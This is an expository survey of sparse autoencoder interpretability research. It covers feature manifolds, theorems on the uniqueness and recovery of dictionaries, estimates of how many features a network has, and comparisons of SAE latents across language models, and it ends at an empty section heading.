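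### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts seem to fill several dimensions, which makes rotation a bigger problem than it would be if every feature were a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 on sentences that varied one quantity at a time. Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix and colours a curved surface. They call these shapes manifolds, but acknowledge that the shapes may not meet the strict mathematical definition. When they moved the activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's probabilities for the day names also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

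An SAE can represent a circle in two ways. A small group of latents can span the plane that contains it, and a rotated group may work just as well. Or each latent can cover a short arc, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. For a continuous quantity such as hue, there may be no natural boundary between arcs. Two runs could therefore learn different latents that describe the same circle equally well, which Bhalla and colleagues offer as an explanation for the instability between runs. The recurring subspaces that Gerasimov and colleagues found are at least compatible with this explanation.

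Their own theorem also guarantees the subspace, but not a particular basis for it. Suppose a manifold lies in k dimensions and k decoder vectors span them. If the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1) and the reconstruction error is low, an ideal sparse code uses this group of vectors throughout the manifold. For a circle in a plane, the coherence must be below ⅓. But the theorem takes the dictionary as given, and a rotated group of vectors could satisfy the same conditions.

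Real SAEs did neither cleanly. Across five types of SAE, the explained variance of the manifolds kept rising as more latents were added, well beyond the number of dimensions each manifold needed. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution, because many partly redundant latents represent each manifold together.

They also compared the dictionaries of different SAEs. The decoder vectors agreed only weakly, but the activations agreed strongly on inputs from a single manifold. Good reconstruction would produce some of this agreement by itself, since an SAE can't reconstruct a circle without preserving its shape. The comparison involved different types of SAE, so it doesn't directly test whether manifolds explain the differences between seeds.

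If the group is the real unit, researchers need a way to find it without already knowing the concept. Bhalla and colleagues fitted an Ising model, which estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or apart, after accounting for the other latents. Latents that span a manifold together should have positive couplings, and those that cover different parts of it should have negative ones. For colours, days and temperature, the couplings separated the three groups much better than decoder cosines did. The test was small, with only three latents per concept, and they consider the method unreliable when latents respond to a mixture of things.

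### Recovery under extreme sparsity

Even features that are single directions are hard to recover when several are active at once. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study independent features, each absent with probability S, that a network compresses into fewer dimensions. Their simplified SAE has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. They prove that, as S approaches 1, the SAE with the lowest error recovers the true features exactly and is unique up to the order of its latents. The result requires as many latents as features, and no two feature directions may have a positive cosine.

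The proof works because at most one feature is active at a time in this limit. The active feature's latent gets the correct activation, while every other latent gets zero or a negative value, which the ReLU sets to zero. When several features are active, the interference adds up. In one example from the paper, three features share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their true strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0 because the second and third features nearly cancel.

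The theorem does not allow positive cosines between feature directions, which limits it to at most 2n features in n dimensions, or 1,536 features in 768 dimensions. It excludes the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network, because neighbouring directions there have a cosine of 0.31. It would also exclude a language model that stores many times more features than it has dimensions, however rare those features were.

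Cui and colleagues also propose a reweighted reconstruction error, which gives less weight to dimensions that mix more features. It improved their measures of interpretability, but the uniqueness theorem doesn't extend to it.

### A theorem for trained SAEs

Nelson and colleagues avoid assumptions about the true features and instead state conditions on a pair of trained SAEs. Their theorem guarantees that the decoder vectors and activations nearly match, up to order and sign, if:

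- both SAEs reconstruct almost every input with a small enough error;
- the restricted isometry property holds for the latents active on any two observed inputs taken together;
- for each latent, there are two inputs on which it is the only active latent in common, which rules out pairs that always occur together;
- for each observed combination of active latents, the activations vary in every direction.

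The proof resembles the example with planes. Inputs with the same active latents lie near a flat patch in activation space. If both SAEs reconstruct these inputs well, the two SAEs' patches must nearly coincide. Two patches that share one latent meet in a line, which gives that latent's direction in both SAEs.

After the paper's acceptance, Nelson and colleagues tried to check the proof in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They found that the condition on varied activations was too weak, because the varied inputs need to share a combination of active latents in the second SAE as well as in the first. They repaired the proof with a stronger condition. Lean has checked the main bounds, but not the step that derives the bounds' assumptions from the new condition.

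The required reconstruction error is tiny. For 40 active latents, even with perfectly orthogonal active directions, the formal version of the theorem requires

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta}{24\sqrt{40}} \approx 0.0066\,\zeta$$

where ζ measures the variety of the activations and can be at most about 1 for inputs of length one. On Pythia-160M, the SAEs in the paper had squared errors of about 0.15 to 0.18, which correspond to a typical error of about 0.4. This is at least 60 times too large. The bound is probably very pessimistic, since one SAE trained on artificial data was almost perfectly stable with a typical error of 0.03. But for existing SAEs of language models, the theorem suggests what might help and guarantees nothing.

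The theorem also cannot rule out stable mistakes. If a latent for "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, the pair violates the third condition, because any two inputs that share "labrador" also share "dog". Absorption removes the violation by switching "dog" off for labradors. The resulting SAE could satisfy the theorem's conditions even though its "dog" latent misses labradors.

The proposed remedy has three parts. It allows negative activations, so that the dictionary doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions. It also penalizes overlap between the directions of latents that are likely to be active together, and it uses an encoder that refines its estimate in five steps. Each row in the table adds one part to the row above. The last column gives the latents active in both runs as a share of those active in either.

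| SAE on Pythia-160M | Squared error | Average decoder cosine | Shared active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Allowing negative activations made the SAEs much more stable, but the full remedy was slightly less stable than ordinary TopK. On the vision model DINOv2, the version with the overlap penalty shared more of its active latents than any other version (0.585, against 0.519 for TopK), and the full remedy again shared the fewest. The theorem's conditions therefore haven't yet produced a method that is reliably more stable on real activations.

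### What optimality alone implies

Dorrell assumes nothing about how the data arose and asks what must be true of any dictionary that minimises the usual loss with an L1 penalty. The analysis lets the activations take their best values for each input, without the limits of an encoder. For two latents whose decoder vectors have an angle θ between them, one necessary condition is

$$\min_{f_1=0} a_2 \;\le\; -\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{f_1=0} a_2, \qquad a_2 = \frac{f_2-\bar f_2}{\bar f_2}$$

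Here f₁ and f₂ are the activations of the two latents, and the minimum and maximum are over inputs where the first latent is off. The bar stands for the average over all inputs, so a₂ is −1 whenever the second latent is off.

Let the first latent be "dog" and the second "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, so is "labrador", and a₂ is always −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two latents would need the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain a latent that is active only when another is. Splitting and absorption both solve this by making the latents mutually exclusive, and better training on the same objective would not remove either.

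Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small. The 3,700 sufficiently active latents form about 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the condition on the kind of text used for training. Some did on French, German and computer code. The SAE therefore passed a test it could have failed on training-like text, but the condition is necessary but not sufficient, so passing doesn't show that the dictionary is optimal or unique.

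As with "blue square", one latent pointing straight at an input has a lower L1 penalty than two that add up to it. With a large enough dictionary, one optimal solution therefore gives every data point its own latent, except that points in the same direction from the decoder's offset can share one and points close enough to the offset need none. This counts against the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features. At least under this objective, it could instead return a list of directions in the data.

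The objective can also split one quantity into two latents. Dorrell proves that data varying along a single line need at most two latents. When the L1 penalty is very small, a quantity needs one latent if it is at its minimum more than half the time, and two latents with opposite directions if it is above its minimum more than half the time.

### Assumptions that researchers can check

Some of these conditions depend only on the trained SAE and its activations, while others refer to true features that nobody can observe.

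| Assumption | Can researchers check it on a real model? |
|---|---|
| Low coherence | Yes, from the decoder vectors |
| Large spark | Not for large dictionaries |
| Restricted isometry for observed combinations | Approximately, on a sample of inputs |
| No two latents always active together | Partly, though a sample may miss rare exceptions |
| Varied activations within each combination | Hardly, because most exact combinations probably recur too rarely |
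| Low reconstruction error | Yes on a sample, but not for every possible input |
| Extremely sparse, independent true features without positive cosines | No |

Nelson and colleagues estimate restricted isometry from the squared cosines between latents that are likely to be active together. The estimate is zero if all these latents are at right angles to each other and about 0.10 for random directions in their setting. On Pythia-160M, it was 0.183 for TopK and 0.114 with the overlap penalty, so the penalty removed most of the excess over random directions. But the estimate is an average, and the theorem depends on the worst combination of latents.

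### No unique optimum, or failed training?

Two training runs can learn different features because the objective has several equally good solutions, or because training stops at a solution that isn't the best. In the rotation example, all the solutions are optimal, so a better training algorithm wouldn't make the runs agree. It would help if there were one best dictionary and the runs got stuck in different local minima. If the final losses differ, at least one run missed the optimum, but nearly equal losses are compatible with either explanation.

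The encoder can also fail when training has found good decoder vectors. Nelson and colleagues tested this by replacing the encoder with a slower algorithm that selects latents one by one for each input. On artificial data with random feature directions, SAEs that allowed negative activations shared 49% of their active latents between runs. With the same dictionaries and the slower algorithm, they shared 91%, so the encoder caused most of the disagreement. On Pythia-160M, however, the share was higher with the encoder (63%) than with the slower algorithm (40%).

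Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is the main remaining obstacle on real activations, because the five-step encoder reconstructed best but agreed least between runs. The same result could also occur if a more flexible SAE has more solutions of nearly equal quality, as we would expect if many concepts are manifolds. Their experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

Dorrell's analysis provides a test that could, in principle, show that a dictionary is globally optimal. If a dictionary is locally optimal and its reconstruction error is at most λ on every data point, no dictionary of any size has a lower loss. If two different dictionaries both passed this test, the optimum would not be unique. But a dictionary with too few latents would fail even if it were the best possible for its size, so failing would not show that training went wrong.

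## How many features does a network have?

Researchers have proposed several quantities as answers, and these can differ by many orders of magnitude for the same layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven that the literature calls capacity. Some depend only on the geometry of the activation space, some on what a decoder can read from it, and some on what the network can compute.

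*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) lists four numbers, each much larger than the one before: the features active on one input, the neurons, the total features, and the possible patterns of active features. If a network has 1,000 features and at most three are active at once, there are about 167 million possible patterns. A count of a network's features should be the third number, but many of the available measurements and limits are for one of the others.

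### Latents that are ever active

The simplest count is the number of latents in an SAE that are alive, meaning active on at least one token of a large sample. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and checked them on 10 million tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the shares of dead latents, from which the number alive follows:

| Dictionary size | Dead | Alive |
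|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The dictionary grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew only about elevenfold. The researchers expected better training to leave fewer latents dead, so the slower growth may not be the start of a plateau. The count also depends on the size of the sample, because a latent that is active on average once in 100 million tokens has a 90% chance of looking dead in a sample of 10 million.

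Even the largest dictionary seemed incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them. To search for a concept, they gave the model a prompt that ended with the concept's name and took the five most active latents on the last token. The model then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept, so the test depends on what the latents mean.

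The researchers inferred that the model has many more features than they had found, which assumes that it has a separate feature for each borough. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also points out that a model could represent New York City with one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. In that case, the lack of a latent for a particular place would not be evidence that the researchers had missed a feature.

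Whether a concept had its own latent depended largely on how often its name occurred in the text. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of finding a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. By this rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. So over the range tested, the number of features found depended mostly on the dictionary size the researchers chose, and larger dictionaries kept representing rarer concepts.

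Pooling the latents from several runs wouldn't determine the number of features either. The pool grows with each run, and its size also depends on how one removes duplicates, because similarity isn't transitive.

Experimenters also chose the count in some older methods. *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes a study of the chess program AlphaZero that factorised 640,000 256-entry activation vectors into non-negative parts. The researchers tried several numbers of features and settled on 36. With this method, adding a 37th feature can change the other 36. Singular value decomposition avoids this problem. It finds the perpendicular directions that capture most of the activations' squared length, and adding a direction leaves the earlier ones unchanged. But it can never return more features than the space has dimensions, so it rules out superposition.

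### How many directions fit

Geometry puts a limit on the number of features if each must have its own direction and no two directions may overlap too much. For two random directions in n dimensions with cosine c,

$$\Pr(|c| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$$

N random directions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If N is at most $e^{n\epsilon^2/4}$, the pairs' chances of having an absolute cosine above ε add up to less than 1, so some set of N directions has no such pair. The table shows how many directions this argument guarantees.

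| Largest cosine allowed | 768 dimensions | 1,536 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 46 |
| 0.2 | 2,164 | 4.7 million |
| 0.3 | 32 million | 10¹⁵ |

These numbers are lower bounds. The one in the first row is even lower than the number of perpendicular directions, because choosing directions at random is inefficient when the tolerance is strict. But the number grows exponentially with the dimension and depends heavily on the tolerance, and nobody knows what tolerance a language model needs.

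Shi and colleagues also give a limit from the other side, the Welch bound. Among N directions in n dimensions, with N larger than n, the largest absolute cosine is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}$$

In 768 dimensions, a tolerance of 0.03 allows at most 2,484 directions. As the number of directions N increases, the lower bound on the tolerance rises toward 1/√768, or about 0.036, but never exceeds it. The bound therefore sets no limit on N at a tolerance of 0.04.

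Finite precision doesn't limit the number of features much either. Suppose each of the 768 entries can take only 16 distinguishable values, which allows 2³⁰⁷² different activation vectors. If every input has 40 active features and each combination needs its own vector, there could still be about 10²⁴ features.

A direction is of little use to the network unless later layers can read the feature's value despite interference, and how many features they can read depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features stored in a single dimension as h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A ReLU decoder returns ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second, so it errs only when both are present. It explains this share of each feature's variance:

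$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

At p = 5%, a ReLU decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear decoder explains 50% at any p. If we count a feature only when a decoder explains at least 90% of its variance, this dimension has two features with a ReLU decoder and none with a linear one.

The same dependence appears with many features. If at most k are active at once, suitable directions and a decoder that searches for a sparse solution can recover them from a number of dimensions proportional to k log(N/k). A single linear map that works for every combination needs a number nearly proportional to k². Turning the first result round, n dimensions are enough for about

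$$N = k\,e^{n/(Ck)}$$

features, where C is a constant that depends on the details. For n = 768 and k = 40, this gives 9 billion features if C is 1 and 590,000 if C is 2. The proportional limit in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues is consistent with this formula, because at a fixed sparsity k grows along with N.

Storing features takes less room than computing with them. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit showed in 2024 that N yes-or-no features can be stored in a number of dimensions proportional to log N. But a network n neurons wide can compute at most about n²/log n outputs for certain families of logical tasks. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes constructions that reach roughly n^1.5 and nearly n². For a width of 768, these powers are about 21,000 and 590,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. These numbers are much closer to the dictionary sizes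 researchers use, but they come from artificial tasks and carefully built networks, so they can't serve as estimates for a language model.

### A share of a dimension for each feature

Elhage and colleagues measured how their toy networks divided the available dimensions among the features. If w_i is the direction of feature i, including its length, its dimensionality is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

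The hat marks a vector rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1. If two features have opposite directions of length one, the denominator is 1² + (−1)² = 2, so each has a dimensionality of ½. Each of the five features in the pentagon has a dimensionality of 2/5. When all features were equally important and equally sparse, the dimensionalities in the toy networks clustered at such fractions, and their average stayed near 1 or near ½ over wide ranges of sparsity.

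The features' dimensionalities add up to at most the number of dimensions in the layer. If they add up to 768 in a 768-dimensional layer and average one half, the layer has 1,536 features. But computing the average requires knowing the features' directions. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) raises this objection, and adds that a dimensionality near 0 is ambiguous, because the network may not have learned the feature or may have stored it in a crowded part of the space.

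Using an SAE's decoder vectors in place of the true directions wouldn't solve the problem. Two identical decoder vectors would get half a dimension each, just like two opposite features, because the formula squares the overlaps. A hundred copies would get a hundredth each, so dividing the number of dimensions by the average would count every copy as a feature.

Elhage and colleagues also used a simpler total, the sum of the squared lengths of all the w_i. It approximates the number of features in the toy networks because represented features have lengths near one and the others near zero. If the scale of the weights is arbitrary, the total doesn't approximate the number of features, since doubling every weight would quadruple it.

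### The effective number of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, wanted a count that works without known features. They train an SAE and compute each latent's share of the total activation over a sample of inputs:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_t f_i(t)}{\sum_j\sum_t f_j(t)}$$

The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

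$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Three latents with equal shares give an F of 3. With shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is

$$0.5\ln 2 + 0.25\ln 4 + 0.25\ln 4 \approx 1.04$$

and F is about 2.83. Ecologists use the same formula for the effective number of species, which is lower when a few species make up most of the population. A latent that is rarely or weakly active therefore adds little, and a dead latent adds nothing.

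Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. They define the degree of superposition as F divided by the actual number of neurons. This interpretation of F is doubtful because three features that vary independently need three dimensions, however unequal their shares, yet shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give an F of only 1.48. Splitting the latent with a share of 0.5 in the earlier example into two with shares of 0.25 each also raises F from 2.83 to 4, although the network hasn't changed.

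The measure, F, was tested on 100 toy networks that compress 20 features into 5 neurons. Values of F from SAEs with 40 latents had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the networks' known weights. A correlation this high supports using F to rank networks, but it doesn't show that the counts are accurate, because doubling every count would leave the correlation unchanged.

In another test, Bereska and colleagues used a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three parity tasks, in which it must tell whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. They increased the dictionary size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a sparsity penalty of at least 0.1, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, F kept growing across all the sizes tested, which they attribute to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the latents. So F can be less sensitive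 to dictionary size than the number of live latents is, but only if the experimenter picks a suitable penalty.

The best evidence for an absolute count comes from very small algorithms. Tracr is a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. Bereska and colleagues took one compiled program that reverses a sequence and another that sorts one, and compressed the networks into fewer and fewer dimensions. F settled at 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, both in these networks and in transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks. The researchers didn't derive these numbers from the programs, but performance got worse when a network had fewer dimensions than these counts, which gives them some independent support.

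In a single training run on addition modulo 53, F fell sharply when the network suddenly went from memorising its examples to answering new ones correctly, a transition known as grokking. One might expect this fall if a compact rule replaced a table of memorised answers.

Counts for one layer of the language model Pythia-70M vary widely. The output of the feedforward block at layer 1 has 512 dimensions. A public SAE for it has 32,768 latents, of which about 21,000 were active in the sample. F is 5,600 in the paper's text but 10,000 in a figure caption. The text also reports 20 features per neuron, which fits only the higher number. Either value of F is below the number of active latents and above the number of dimensions, but both results depend on the SAE.

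Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks analysed in the same way, rather than reading it as a literal count. They used it to study adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. F as much as doubled in some networks that had to tell two classes apart, and fell by up to 60% in some with ten classes. SAEs trained from different random starting weights can give different counts for the same network, which could still affect such comparisons.

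### Choosing the dictionary with the shortest description

One way to choose a dictionary size is to minimize description length. Suppose someone has to transmit a set of activation vectors using an SAE. The message must contain the dictionary, the active latents for each token with their activations, and a correction for the reconstruction error. The best dictionary is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied this principle to SAEs in 2024, and Bereska and colleagues present their own measure as an extension of that work.

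With N latents, k of them active on each token, b bits for each activation and T tokens, the length per token is

$$\frac{B_{\text{dictionary}}}{T} + \log_2\binom{N}{k} + kb + B_{\text{correction}}$$

The second term is the number of bits needed to specify which latents are active. For 32,768 latents, 40 active and 8 bits per activation, the second and third terms add up to 761 bits. Doubling the dictionary raises this to 801 bits if 40 latents are still active, because each takes one more bit to identify. If the larger dictionary needs only 37 active latents, the sum falls to 745 bits. A larger dictionary therefore reduces the total number of bits only if it uses fewer latents per token or leaves less error to correct.

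Minimising description length can also produce simpler features where a sparsity penalty produces combinations. The earlier example of coloured shapes has three colours and three shapes, with every combination equally common. Naming one of the nine combinations takes log₂ 9 bits. Naming a colour and then a shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 bits, which is the same. The dictionary of colours and shapes has six vectors instead of nine, so its total message is shorter. But this works only if the code relies on every input having exactly one colour and one shape. A code that allows any two of the six latents needs log₂ 15 bits per input, so with enough inputs the dictionary of nine combinations gives the shorter message.

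The answer also depends on the amount of data. A dictionary of 32,768 vectors with 768 entries each takes about 201 million bits at 8 bits per entry. That is 201 bits per token over a million tokens, but 0.025 over 8 billion. With more data, a latent for a rare feature can save more bits than it adds, even if it didn't on a smaller dataset. Description length therefore gives a definite number of features only for a given dataset, code and precision.

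### Features that are not single directions

All these counts assume that each feature is one direction or one latent. Some concepts don't fit this assumption, such as the time concepts that *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) found represented as circles. A circle could count as one two-dimensional feature, two axes, or four latents, since an SAE with non-negative activations needs a separate latent for each end of an axis.

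An SAE may use far more than four latents to represent a circle. Suppose the activation vectors lie on a circle of radius 1, the decoder vectors are evenly spaced around it, and only one latent can be active at a time. With the best possible latent activations, the average squared error is 0.18 for 4 latents, 0.05 for 8 and 0.006 for 24. Each additional latent reduces the error slightly, but it never reaches zero. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on a circle and found that the loss kept falling gradually as the latents covered shorter arcs, and that the SAEs could use dozens of latents before it levelled off.

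They asked whether this could stop larger SAEs from finding rarer features. In their model, each latent serves only one feature, and different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Training then amounts to distributing N latents so as to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Here p_i is now how often feature i occurs, not its share of activation, n_i is the number of latents assigned to it, and L_i is the loss on that feature. If every feature is a single direction with a fixed strength, its first latent removes most of its loss and a second removes no more. The best dictionary then covers the N most frequent features with one latent each. This would explain why the latents for Claude 3 Sonnet followed the frequency of concepts.

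Suppose a circular feature occurs on half of all inputs, and another latent would lower the loss on those inputs by 0.03. That latent would lower the average loss over all inputs by 0.015. A latent for a new feature that occurs on 1% of inputs would lower it by at most 0.01, so the SAE does better by using the latent for the circle.

For the general case, Michaud and colleagues assume that frequency falls with rank as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on every feature falls as n_i^−β. A small β means that a feature goes on rewarding extra latents for a long time. If α is less than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, it grows only as

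$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

and the share of latents that go to new features shrinks towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only five times as many features.

A single common manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation with α = 0.5, where only the most frequent feature was a manifold and β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The other 97 million latents went to the manifold. Comparing the gains from the two uses of a latent gives roughly the same result. Adding a latent to a manifold that already has n latents gains βn^−(1+β), while adding one for the feature of rank i gains about i^−1.5. With β = 0.05 and n close to 100 million, the two gains are equal when i is about 3 million.

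Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this regime, because nobody knows the true α or β. To estimate α, they looked at how often the latents of two public Gemma 2 SAEs are active. On a log-log plot, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, from which they infer an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But under their own definition the slope should be −(1+α), which makes α about −0.26 and −0.43. Those values are below any positive β, so they would put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Absorption and the covering of manifolds also distort latent frequencies, which makes them a poor guide to feature frequencies.

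The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same length, β was only about 0.05, and the loss was still improving at 10,000 latents. When the points varied in length between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably because an encoder's offset can confine a latent to a narrow arc only if all points have about the same length. Michaud and colleagues consider varying lengths more realistic, and take this result as the best argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in practice.

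If many latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder vectors should lie close together. In Gemma 2 SAEs, few latents had a very near neighbour. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour at a cosine similarity above 0.97, and in the one dictionary examined more closely, those neighbours were all dead. In the vision model Inception-v1, a sizeable fraction of latents had very near neighbours, but these may be duplicates, which an L1 penalty hardly discourages. The test would also miss manifolds with more dimensions, where latents can spread out. For example, eight dimensions have room for 240 directions at least 60 degrees apart from each other.

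The dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B adds to the concern, because it suggests that real SAEs use more latents for a manifold than a set of axes would need. How many more they use, and how badly this affects rarer features, depends on the same unknown frequencies and shapes.

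## Do different models learn the same features?

Two SAEs trained on one network share an activation space, so the cosine between their decoder vectors is meaningful, but this is usually not true of SAEs trained on different networks. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so the cosine between their decoder vectors is undefined. Even when the dimensions match, the cosine is usually uninformative because each network's axes are arbitrary. Rotating all of a model's activation vectors, and undoing the rotation in every weight matrix that takes them as input, would change every decoder vector without changing the features or (apart from some complications with normalisation) the model's predictions.

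A comparison between models therefore has to start from something they have in common, which is usually the text they read.

### Correlating activations on the same text

Researchers can run the same text through two models, apply each model's own SAE, and correlate every latent in one SAE with every latent in the other. Bricken and colleagues did this for two one-layer models. Lan, Torr and colleagues extended it to pairs of Pythia, Gemma and Llama models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They matched each latent to the one in the other SAE that it correlated with most strongly.

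Lan and colleagues compared only models that split text into the same tokens, since otherwise it is unclear which activations correspond. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) matches activations across four models with different tokenizers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. One model may have "1989" as a single token, while another splits it into "198" and "9". The method widens each model's window of tokens until all four windows cover the same text, then takes each model's activation at the last token in its window. In 93% of cases, a single token in each model was enough.

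They trained a separate SAE with 32,768 latents for each model and looked for each latent's best match in the other models' SAEs. They also matched the latents of two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds, and matched the raw entries of the activation vectors.

| What is matched | Median best correlation |
|---|---|
| Activation entries of different models | 0.14 |
| Latents of SAEs for different models | 0.45 |
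| Latents of two SAEs for the same model | 0.77 |

If the four models had exactly the same features and their latents differed only because of randomness in SAE training, the middle figure should be close to 0.77. It is much lower, so differences between the models seem to lower it as well. But the 0.77 comes from a single pair of SAEs on a single model. The correlation might also be lower because the models have the same features at different depths or with different relative strengths.

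A best match can have a high correlation by chance. If two latents from different SAEs are both active on the same token and on no other token in the sample, their correlation is exactly 1. Ognev and colleagues guarded against this by requiring both latents to be active at least ten times. Lan and colleagues used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models, so a latent that is active once in 10,000 tokens would be active about twice in their sample.

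### Comparing the geometry of matched latents

Two dictionaries might have their latents arranged in the same way even if their axes differ. For example, the latents for months might form a circle in both. After matching the latents, Lan and colleagues tested for this with two measures that rotation doesn't affect.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two decoder vectors within each dictionary, then the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Take the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example. The distances are 1.41 between the first two, 0.89 between the first and third, and 0.63 between the second and third. A second model, with three dimensions, might have the vectors (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), which have the same three distances, so the RSA score is 1. Matching the latents wrongly, by swapping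 the last two, would lower the score to 0.5.

The other measure, SVCCA, first discards the directions in which the decoder vectors vary least. It then finds weighted sums of the coordinates in one space that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other, across the matched pairs. The score is the average of these correlations. Because the weights can take any value, SVCCA tolerates stretching as well as rotation, so a high score is easier to get than with RSA.

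For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the same latents at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. Both scores are far above chance, but an RSA of 0.195 means the distances between latents agree only weakly across the two models.

These scores also describe a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded most strongly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept a pair only if the two latents shared a keyword among their top five tokens. They also removed cases in which several latents had the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained, and the filtering raised the scores. It also made the result depend on what the latents respond to.

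Within groups of latents that respond to related words, the scores were often high. These are for layer 3 of Pythia-70m and layer 5 of Pythia-160m:

| Group | Latents | SVCCA | SVCCA with random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Smaller groups score higher by chance because fewer points are easier to fit, so raw scores are not comparable between groups of different sizes. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, the countries group scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairing, but with 21 latents the difference was not statistically significant.

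Two models can have well-matched latents without a similar geometry, or a similar geometry without well-matched latents. Lan and colleagues report that a set of latent pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score of only 0.03. These latents are active on much the same tokens in both models, but the models arrange them differently. The hypothesis of Lan and colleagues is about the arrangement, so it could hold even if SAEs for different models learned different features, as long as those features spanned similar spaces.

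The share of latents that are matched across models depends on the SAEs as well as the models. When Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, only 2% to 4% of pairs passed the filters, compared with 20% to 30% for public SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion tokens. Only 7% of pairs passed for Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, even though the two models are closely related. Differences between their SAEs may explain this low figure better than differences between the models, since one SAE had twice as many latents as the other and used a different activation function.

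Random pairing is also a weak control. Beating it shows that the matching carries information, but that information might come from the text rather than from anything the models learned. SAEs trained on two networks with random weights would still both have latents for the word "the", because each network receives a distinct vector for each token. Lan and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70m with random weights (except in the layer that turns tokens into vectors). These SAEs explained 71% of the variance on average, compared with 75% for the trained model, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a model has learned features. A convincing comparison would match latents between untrained models in the same way and subtract that level of agreement.

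### Comparing layers

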